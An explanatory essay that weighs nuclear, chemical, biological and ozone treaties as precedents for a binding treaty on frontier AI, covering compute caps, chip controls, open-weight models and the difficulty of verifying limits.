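# Arms control history as an analogy for a binding treaty on frontier AI

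## The treaties, and the AI treaty they are compared with

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit how they develop, hold, spread or use a weapon or military technology. States have attempted it for centuries, and since the 1960s they have signed major treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some researchers and officials now want a comparable binding treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No such treaty exists, so both supporters and sceptics base their arguments on existing arms control treaties.

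The argument by analogy is that states restrained an earlier dangerous technology by treaty, AI resembles that technology in the respects that made restraint possible, and so a treaty could restrain AI too. A typical version, from a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, is that nuclear technology outgrew national regulation and states responded with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so AI now needs an international organisation of its own. The argument depends on the claimed resemblance. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) says a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI if the AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor and control. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer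 looks to the governance of genetic engineering instead.

### A cap on training compute

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an AI treaty, with a note on precedent after each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by which they mean AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The main tool is an upper limit on training compute.

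Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a treaty would forbid a training run or require the developer to declare it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas operations are fairly easy to define and measure.

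Their draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer's government must report each one in advance, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of existing models, so that developers can't use it to avoid the main limit. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The main limit is low for general-purpose models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the limit.

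A limit on hardware backs up the limit on training. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored facility. One H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at the standard precision, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. They would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at full speed, or four years at half speed, but they would pass 10<sup>22</sup> in about a week at full speed. The hardware limit would therefore be a real obstacle to a forbidden training run, but it would do little to stop someone from carrying out a smaller run without reporting it.

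The same number of operations also yields more capability every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three annually. If that rate held for five years, a run at the cap would achieve what now takes about 240 times as much compute. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) adopts a similar cap as a working model but accepts that it would not pause AI development, because progress in algorithms and training data would continue. Scher and colleagues want a halt, so their draft also restricts research on more capable AI and lets the governing body lower the thresholds.

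That governing body would be a council of two, the United States and China, with room for other members later. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical staff who run the system day to day. The arrangement depends on verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a party complies with an agreement and judging that evidence. States can verify through inspectors from an international organisation, through their own satellites and intelligence services, or through both. This draft intends to use both. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also caution that the precedents in their historical notes show that a mechanism can be put into effect, "not that it will be effective".

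As of December 2026, no treaty in force caps the development of frontier AI. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council what cooperation would have to include, beginning with basics such as common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also repeated an older call for a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, a separate project that concerns particular weapons, not general-purpose models.

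The closest thing to an exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin think tank Global Public Policy Institute, calls it the first binding international AI treaty. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on how capable a model may become. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that it excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet in general use. In mid-2026, the convention's entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), listed 20 signatories, including the United States and the European Union but not China. Only the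 EU had ratified the convention, and it had not entered into force.

### Five earlier regimes

Most of the treaties in this debate deal with dual-use technology, which has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons. A treaty on such a technology has to stop the dangerous use without ending the civilian one, and a treaty on AI would face the same difficulty.

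| Regime | Dates | What it restricts | Who is bound | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Signed 1968, in force 1970 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | 191 parties | No organisation of its own; the IAEA inspects |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | All development, production and stockpiling | Nearly 190 parties | Conferences of the parties, with a small support unit |
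| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | All development, production, stockpiling and use | 193 parties | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| SALT to New START | 1972 to 2026 | Numbers of long-range nuclear arms | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Joint commissions of the two states |
| Montreal Protocol | Signed 1987, in force 1989 | Production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals | 198 parties | Meetings of the parties, with a UN secretariat |

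The NPT divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but may not hand them over or help others to build them. All other members promise never to acquire any. This is non-proliferation in the strict sense, which means preventing more states or groups from acquiring a technology that some already have. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

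States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit military use. Under the NPT, it later took on the job of checking that non-nuclear members keep their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, the agency has 178 member states and a governing board of 35. Thirteen of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 with geographical balance in mind. The agency inspects and reports, but the power to punish violations lies with the UN Security Council.

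The BWC and the CWC require every member to give up the weapons, including states that already had them. The CWC adds a duty to destroy existing stocks under international supervision. The treaties differ most in their institutions. The OPCW, which oversees the CWC, has inspectors, a director-general and an executive council of 41 states, and its designers modelled it on the IAEA. The BWC has no formal procedure for inspections, and members who suspect a violation consult one another.

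Both conventions decide what to ban according to its purpose. A laboratory may hold a dangerous pathogen, and a factory a poisonous chemical, if the type and quantity fit a peaceful use such as medicine or research. A compute cap considers only quantity. Scher and colleagues add a clause under which anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real aim. A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute about motives, but the treaty will also prohibit some harmless projects.

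The treaties between Washington and Moscow centred on agreed numbers. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I, produced two agreements in 1972, a freeze on launchers for long-range missiles and a treaty limiting missile defences. SALT II followed in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, moved from freezing numbers to cutting them, and required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads, by Scher and colleagues' count. It entered into force in 1994, but START II never did. A short treaty known as SORT took effect in 2003. New START replaced it in 2011, with a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side and a term that ran to February 2026. Under START I and New START, the two governments inspected each other and took disputes to a joint commission, which decided by consensus. No international organisation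 supervised any of these agreements.

The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, not an arms control treaty. It covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The harm came from ordinary commercial use. The 1987 text required only a freeze and then a halving of the main chlorofluorocarbons, and the parties later tightened this into a phase-out. This gradual development is part of why the protocol appeals to people who write about AI. The protocol itself grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework convention that set general duties and left the specific ones for later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines whether AI could follow the same route, with a broad convention first and protocols to fill it in. Finke includes environmental treaties for a different reason. Unrestricted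 AI development may carry a risk of extinction, which makes it resemble nuclear and biological weapons, but restricting it means giving up short-term economic benefits, as pollution control does.

### Several analogies under one name

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) classifies arms control by the stage at which it applies. Non-proliferation keeps states from acquiring the underlying technology. A ban lets them have the technology but not the weapon. An arms-limitation treaty lets them have a limited number of weapons, and other agreements restrict only how they use the weapon in war. The NPT, the BWC and New START fall into three different categories. The Montreal Protocol fits none of them because it phases out a commercial product. The arms control analogy is therefore several analogies, which support different conclusions.

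The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows from several treaties. Its preamble and its policy of denying advanced chips to countries that stay outside follow the NPT, and its short-notice inspections come from the CWC. Its precedent for a numerical ceiling is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Its precedents for a ceiling below what the parties already possess are START I and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, the draft also cites the lesser-known protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids a type of weapon in advance.

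Each of these precedents is informative mainly about one part of an AI treaty. The NPT has a long record on keeping latecomers out, but it let the leading powers keep their weapons, whereas a compute cap would bind the leaders first. The evidence on whether two rivals will limit themselves has to come from SALT and START, which needed only two signatures and counted objects that the two governments owned. A cap on training would eventually need the consent of many more states, and much of what it would restrict belongs to private companies. The Montreal Protocol may be the closest of the five precedents in that last respect, because its restrictions fell mainly on chemical manufacturers and their customers.

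## Which lessons are said to carry over, and the objection that AI is too different

Most of the argument over treaty precedents is about nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that this comparison has won out over at least fifty others, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials. People also use it to support opposite policies. Researchers who want to restrain AI study the NPT and the IAEA, while in 2024 a US commission on China invoked the same history to recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring advanced AI. A general likeness to nuclear weapons is therefore little help in choosing between them. To make a useful claim, people have to say which part of nuclear history they expect to repeat with AI, and why.

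### Norms, experts and accidents

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, made three claims of this kind.

One lesson is that states can slow the spread of a weapon by writing a norm against it into treaties, agencies and routines until a breach has serious consequences. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2026 there are nine, though it is debatable how much of this the norm explains. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, extends the lesson to AI safety in general and finds it weaker there. Both stigma and the difficulty of building a bomb restrain governments that might want one, whereas many AI systems are easy to replicate once somebody has paid to invent them. A norm against dangerous AI would therefore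 have less help from technical difficulty. Governments would also have to agree on which of AI's many dangers to stigmatise.

Maas also argues that arms control can come from the work of an organised epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and influence policy on it. The standard nuclear case is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American scientists and strategists had argued for years that defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. They persuaded their own government and then Soviet officials, according to a 1992 history by the political scientist Emanuel Adler that Maas cites.

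AI experts issue similar warnings, and McNamara credits them with helping to move the Biden administration from voluntary guidelines to binding safety rules in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order behind those rules in January 2025. McNamara also cautions that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programmes did. Many of them work for the companies that a treaty would restrict.

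The remaining claim is about accidents, and it relies on a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that the structure of some systems makes them so prone to failure that accidents are "normal". These systems are complex, so their operators can't observe how the parts interact and have to infer it from overall behaviour. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between the parts and trouble in one passes straight to the next. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) gives the American nuclear force as an example. It linked early-warning satellites, command posts and the Chrome Dome bombers, which the United States kept in the air with nuclear weapons on board, so small technical faults and operator errors could grow into major false alarms.

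Maas argues that many AI systems have both properties and act faster than a reactor. Extra safeguards may make matters worse, because each monitor or fail-safe is another part that can fail unnoticed, and people who trust automated safeguards tend to take more risks. A person who must approve every action may approve out of habit. In the 2003 Iraq war, semi-autonomous Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their identification systems failed, although human operators were nominally in charge. The 2019 article therefore calls assurances of "meaningful human control", a common demand in talks on autonomous weapons, "largely inadequate".

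Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, describe a recent case that looks similar. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 168 people, by the Iranian authorities' count. Citing a Military Times investigation, Wan and colleagues attribute the strike to outdated data in the Pentagon's targeting system, Maven, which still listed the school as a military compound, and to people who deferred to the system. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If Wan and colleagues are right, Minab supports the worry about human approval more than the theory of normal accidents, because the error came from an old record rather than a fast chain of failures.

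All three lessons concern military AI, and Maas was not arguing for a cap on civilian models. The accident argument may best support such a cap, because if human supervision can't make a powerful system safe, a limit on what developers build is more useful than a promise about how they will supervise it. The argument about norms is harder to transfer because people need a recognisable act to condemn, and a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations is much less vivid than a nuclear explosion.

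Maas's later survey of 55 analogies for AI, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, gives some reason to think vividness matters. It reports an argument that campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines benefited from stressing the gruesome injuries, and that the same approach worked less well against "killer robots". Maas is also more wary of analogies here than in the 2019 article. Calling AI a strategic asset like nuclear weapons focuses officials on state rivalry and proliferation, while calling it the new electricity focuses them on industry and inequality. Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, or of the physics laboratory CERN, carry hidden assumptions about which problems need global governance and whether a new organisation is feasible. Maas doesn't reject analogies, but treats them as more or less suitable for a given purpose rather than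 right or wrong, and sees the danger in adopting one without noticing the alternatives.

In 2023, Maas and José Jaime Villalobos also reviewed proposals for international AI institutions and sorted them by function, including building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, running joint research and sharing benefits. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would mainly help enforce restrictions, so the case for it doesn't depend on whether AI also needs a scientific panel or a joint laboratory.

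Some arms control specialists still apply the lesson about experts but have largely given up on the treaty. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in July, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) called for governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before it takes forms that are already militarised or difficult to restrict. They think AI is poorly suited to the older kind of treaty, which limits capabilities that states can define and monitor. AI's most important effects may appear in the systems it changes, such as nuclear command or biological research, and inspectors can't count those effects as they count missiles. Existing forums are also slow. At the 2026 NPT review conference, negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft text and still failed to agree on a final document.

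They take gatherings of scientists as their model. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA while those risks were still uncertain, and the Pugwash conferences brought scientists together over nuclear weapons from 1957. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where the three work, assembled more than 100 people from governments, universities and the AI industry at Asilomar. The organisers then released seven principles. One is that AI developers should contribute to governing risks in advance. Another is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control, the assurance that Maas considers inadequate.

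Several leading AI companies and several states have endorsed the need for an ongoing process, and a second conference is due in April 2027. These endorsements don't oblige anyone to hold back a model. Shaw and colleagues admit that many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. Their programme is also narrower than a treaty on frontier AI, because it deals only with AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons.

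### The objection that AI is the wrong kind of technology

Other critics reject the nuclear comparison more completely. The AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (June 2025) bases its case on three differences.

The essay first argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, one used across most of an economy, like electricity. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important geopolitical use is the bomb. AI Frontiers concludes that AI is not a weapon. It might help someone build one, but so would more physics PhDs, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison with degrees is weak, because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, while a copied model can help any number of people at once.

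Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, make a stronger argument based on AI's generality. A nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium reprocessing, so a supplier can offer reactors and fuel on condition that the customer does neither. The United States has nonproliferation arrangements with nearly 50 countries. No such line separates peaceful from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The paper overstates how clear the nuclear line is, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either purpose, but inspectors can at least measure the level of enrichment. A compute threshold is an attempt to give AI a similarly measurable line, but it distinguishes training runs only by size, not by whether the resulting system will be used for harm.

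The AI Frontiers essay also argues that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's strategic position, so what matters is whether the state has one, whereas AI's value rises gradually with performance, as with aircraft or engines. This fairly explains why the NPT polices the step from having no weapon to having one, but it is less accurate about the nuclear powers. Washington and Moscow spent decades bargaining over launchers and warheads, which would have been pointless if only the first bomb counted. Numerical limits like those in SALT and START may suit a technology of gradual value better than the NPT's division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

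The AI Frontiers essay also concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, in which case AI would have the all-or-nothing value that the essay otherwise says it lacks. The essay sets this possibility aside on the grounds that superintelligence is an ambiguous and unproven concept. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to prevent that outcome. Much of this dispute is therefore about what AI will become, which nuclear history can't settle.

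### Can anyone withhold the chips?

The difference that matters most for a treaty is whether the technology depends on an excludable input, meaning one that its holders can keep from others, such as enriched uranium. An AI Frontiers essay describes the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which lets some countries have nuclear materials for energy and denies them to others that want weapons. A cartel works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere, and the essay claims that AI has no such input.

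Advanced chips are the closest counterpart to fissile material. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero accept the comparison to the extent that training an advanced model requires chips, as building a bomb requires fissile material, and that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power in 2024. The AI Frontiers essay counters that smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale despite American export controls, and that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes. On this view, export controls delay the spread of a technology but do not prevent it.

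Open-weight models weaken the control further, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without paying for the training. Gibbons cites two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to such a public release. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and that very little can stop a model from spreading once it is released.

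Open models also follow the leaders closely. In 2024, as Klyman and Piliero observed, anyone could download many models just one generation behind the cutting edge. The NPT has kept latecomers out far more successfully. The AI Frontiers essay argues that if such models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have far less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and controlling a few leading companies would no longer limit the uses that matter.

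It is weaker evidence against a treaty that included China. Laboratories that train open-weight models also need large amounts of computing, and a cap on training would apply to them as well as to the leaders. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, exceeded Scher and colleagues' limit fourfold.

Rising efficiency is the more serious problem for a cap, because it would persist even if every state signed. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that now takes a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> after about four years and three months. A run that small would fall below their draft's reporting threshold, and a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could perform it. The governing body could lower the thresholds, but each reduction would bring more ordinary computing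 under the treaty. Better bomb design also reduces the amount of enriched uranium a weapon needs, but not to a third every year.

These doubts lead the critics to different remedies. AI Frontiers prefers bodies that manage the safe use of already widespread capabilities. Its examples include the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration, along with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It would have existing regulators set AI standards in their own fields.

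Klyman and Piliero propose limiting what states do with AI. Their precedents include the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by warships but not the warships themselves, and the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. The naval agreement also required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest the same for large training runs. Limits on use and advance notice don't depend on controlling an input that can be kept from others. Without that control, they wouldn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, as supporters of a frontier treaty want to do.

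### What a bad fit can still teach

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University takes a third position in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are mostly right about them but miss what researchers use the comparison for.

The evidence is Hatz's review of 43 works. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language writing that combined nuclear terms with AI, then kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations or that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. These rules suit a study of what researchers have learned, but they bias the sample towards work by people who already thought nuclear history worth studying. The review can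 therefore show that the comparison has uses, but not how often it misleads.

The works fall into four problem areas:

| Problem area | Nuclear material that researchers use | A lesson they draw for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Attempts at secrecy before and during the Manhattan Project | Key ideas leak to rivals, so developers shouldn't leave safety work until the last moment |
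| International security and strategy | Deterrence, arms races and the space race | Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT and US-Soviet treaties | Controlling chips may be more feasible than monitoring software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Licensing, liability and incident reporting at nuclear plants | Developers should have to show that risks stay below set limits |

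Hatz finds that work on domestic regulation is quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" met much more criticism. Critics cited the agency's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the difficulty of inspecting software. Most analyses stressed the limits of the model, and many concluded that copying any single institution would be a mistake. Nuclear experience may therefore be more useful to national regulators than to treaty drafters.

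Comparing AI with arms control serves several purposes that don't require the two to be closely similar. One is to supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure behind it. The original concept also makes it easier to state how the AI version differs, since the target is a data centre and the purpose is to stop a project.

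Nuclear history also contains warnings. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. Hatz argues that differences between nuclear weapons and AI can be instructive, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true of policies that worked, but a warning from a failed policy depends on a specific similarity. The leaks from the Manhattan Project are a warning to AI companies only if their secrets are about as easy to steal.

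Finally, the history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s, senior officials seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities, so a comparable proposal for computing power can't be dismissed as unthinkable. This precedent shows only that governments may consider such a plan, not that they are likely to adopt it. The Manhattan Project makes the opposite kind of proposal just as easy to discuss, as the US commission's recommendation showed.

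Hatz reviews only lessons from nuclear precedents, so the conclusions don't extend to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions or the Montreal Protocol. The biological comparison may be more sobering than the nuclear one. Wan and colleagues point out that developers can build autonomous weapons on civilian hardware and redirect a logistics or surveillance model to targeting, much as a biological weapons programme can use ordinary laboratory equipment. If military AI follows the path of the Biological Weapons Convention, they expect states to sign treaties and report voluntarily, without any verification.

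Vermeer's comparison for RAND covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and makes the choice of precedent depend on how AI turns out. Vermeer proposes the nuclear model if AI is dangerous and hard to obtain, the genetic-engineering model if it is dangerous and easy to obtain, and the internet's loose governance if its risks prove minimal. In the second case, Vermeer advises caution about following the example of encryption. Hatz's point about concepts and warnings is compatible with this, but anyone choosing an institution still has to ask which technology AI resembles.

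A dangerous capability may also become easier to obtain over time, which would move it from the nuclear case to the genetic-engineering one. When it is new, only a few developers can afford to train a model that has it, and they do so on chips that somebody could monitor. A generation later, an open-weight model may offer much the same capability to anyone who downloads it. A nuclear-style treaty would therefore have to take effect before the first training run, when nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do.

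## Whether limits on AI could be verified

A treaty on frontier AI would need a way to catch violations before they mattered. States have checked one another's compliance with arms control agreements for more than fifty years, with mixed results.

### What inspectors found and what they missed

Wasil and colleagues examined what overseers could do and how they dealt with violations in five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the BWC and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

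The IAEA missed Iran's secret nuclear programme, the Amad Plan, which began in the late 1990s, until an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. The agency was effective once it had been told where to look. Its inspectors established that Iran had broken its obligations under the NPT, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and much closer monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief.

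The START treaties gave each side far more access. Washington and Moscow exchanged data on their weapons, allowed routine and short-notice inspections, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under START I, inspectors also permanently monitored certain facilities and could check any vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. New START dropped the permanent monitoring, probably in part because it was expensive. These measures depended on each side's continued consent. Russia stopped admitting inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could fully confirm that the other was.

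The OPCW has the strongest formal powers. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state can't refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no state has ever used this right. Syria joined the convention in 2013, went on using chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with investigators. Investigators still established the violation, and the OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but the finding made little difference because Russian vetoes in the Security Council protected Syria from further punishment.

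The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had no inspectors. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned its scale from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989. Members later negotiated a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected that inspections would expose proprietary information and that a cheater could still hide work at undeclared sites.

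They conclude from these cases that an AI agreement needs strong verification, perhaps including challenge inspections and continuous monitoring. It would also need technical staff who can keep up with the field, extra influence for the leading AI powers, benefits for members, and a decision about who punishes violations, since the IAEA and the OPCW both rely on the Security Council to do this.

Five chosen cases can't establish how much difference inspections make. All five are agreements that states reached, so they are little help in explaining why other negotiations failed. Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to detect Biopreparat to the BWC's lack of verification, but the IAEA had inspectors and still missed Iran's programme. The cases are better evidence of how monitoring fails. Inspectors can overlook a site that nobody declared, and a correct finding can have no consequences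 if a powerful state shields the violator.

### Access that reassures also exposes

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a model of why rivals so seldom accept thorough inspections. In it, one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state makes concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating.

Suppose a secret programme has probability λ of succeeding in any one period, and monitoring has probability τ of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A successful programme also becomes known, because the newly armed state uses its strength to bargain. The chance that cheating is discovered is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). With illustrative values of 0.1 for λ and 0.5 for τ, it is 0.55. For the deal to hold, monitoring must be good enough that this chance, multiplied by what the cheater would lose, is at least as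 large as the expected gain from cheating.

A treaty needs more monitoring when a cheater could succeed quickly or gain a great deal. Limiting a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the permitted number is zero. By the same reasoning, a treaty to prevent superintelligence would need extremely close monitoring if a single hidden project could give its owner lasting dominance.

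There is also a maximum level of monitoring. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may learn where a country is vulnerable, and beyond some level of access the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum level of monitoring is no higher than the maximum. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some level of monitoring would always be enough to sustain an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

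In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, weapons inspections conflicted with the regime's security. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even after suspending the programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

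The 1987 treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept the same access to their own plants. They settled on intrusive inspections of a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but revealed no technical details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar instrument from the same treaty, which measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25. An equivalent for AI would confirm that a training run had stayed below the limit and disclose nothing else about it.

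### Missile silos, fermenters and data centres

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two properties that affect inspections. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Inspectors need more access when it is low. The second, integration, is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the wider economy. When integration is high, the same access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

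| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: satellites could check the limits | Warships between the world wars: ordinary intelligence could check the limits |
| **Low distinguishability** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since the 1950s: a ban without verification |

Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed after Moscow refused inspections. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the SALT limits possible. Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better satellites. The explanations are compatible, and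 both suggest that states could do without inspectors once they could count missiles from above.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses a fermenter to illustrate an extreme case of difficult verification. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector may have to examine it closely to tell which, and that could expose unrelated commercial secrets elsewhere in the factory. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall into it.

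That is a forecast, since AI was not among their 24 technologies, a set that excluded anything that only enhances other weapons. They argue the point more fully in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They say nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors of an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms and training data. They therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for such models, and propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI.

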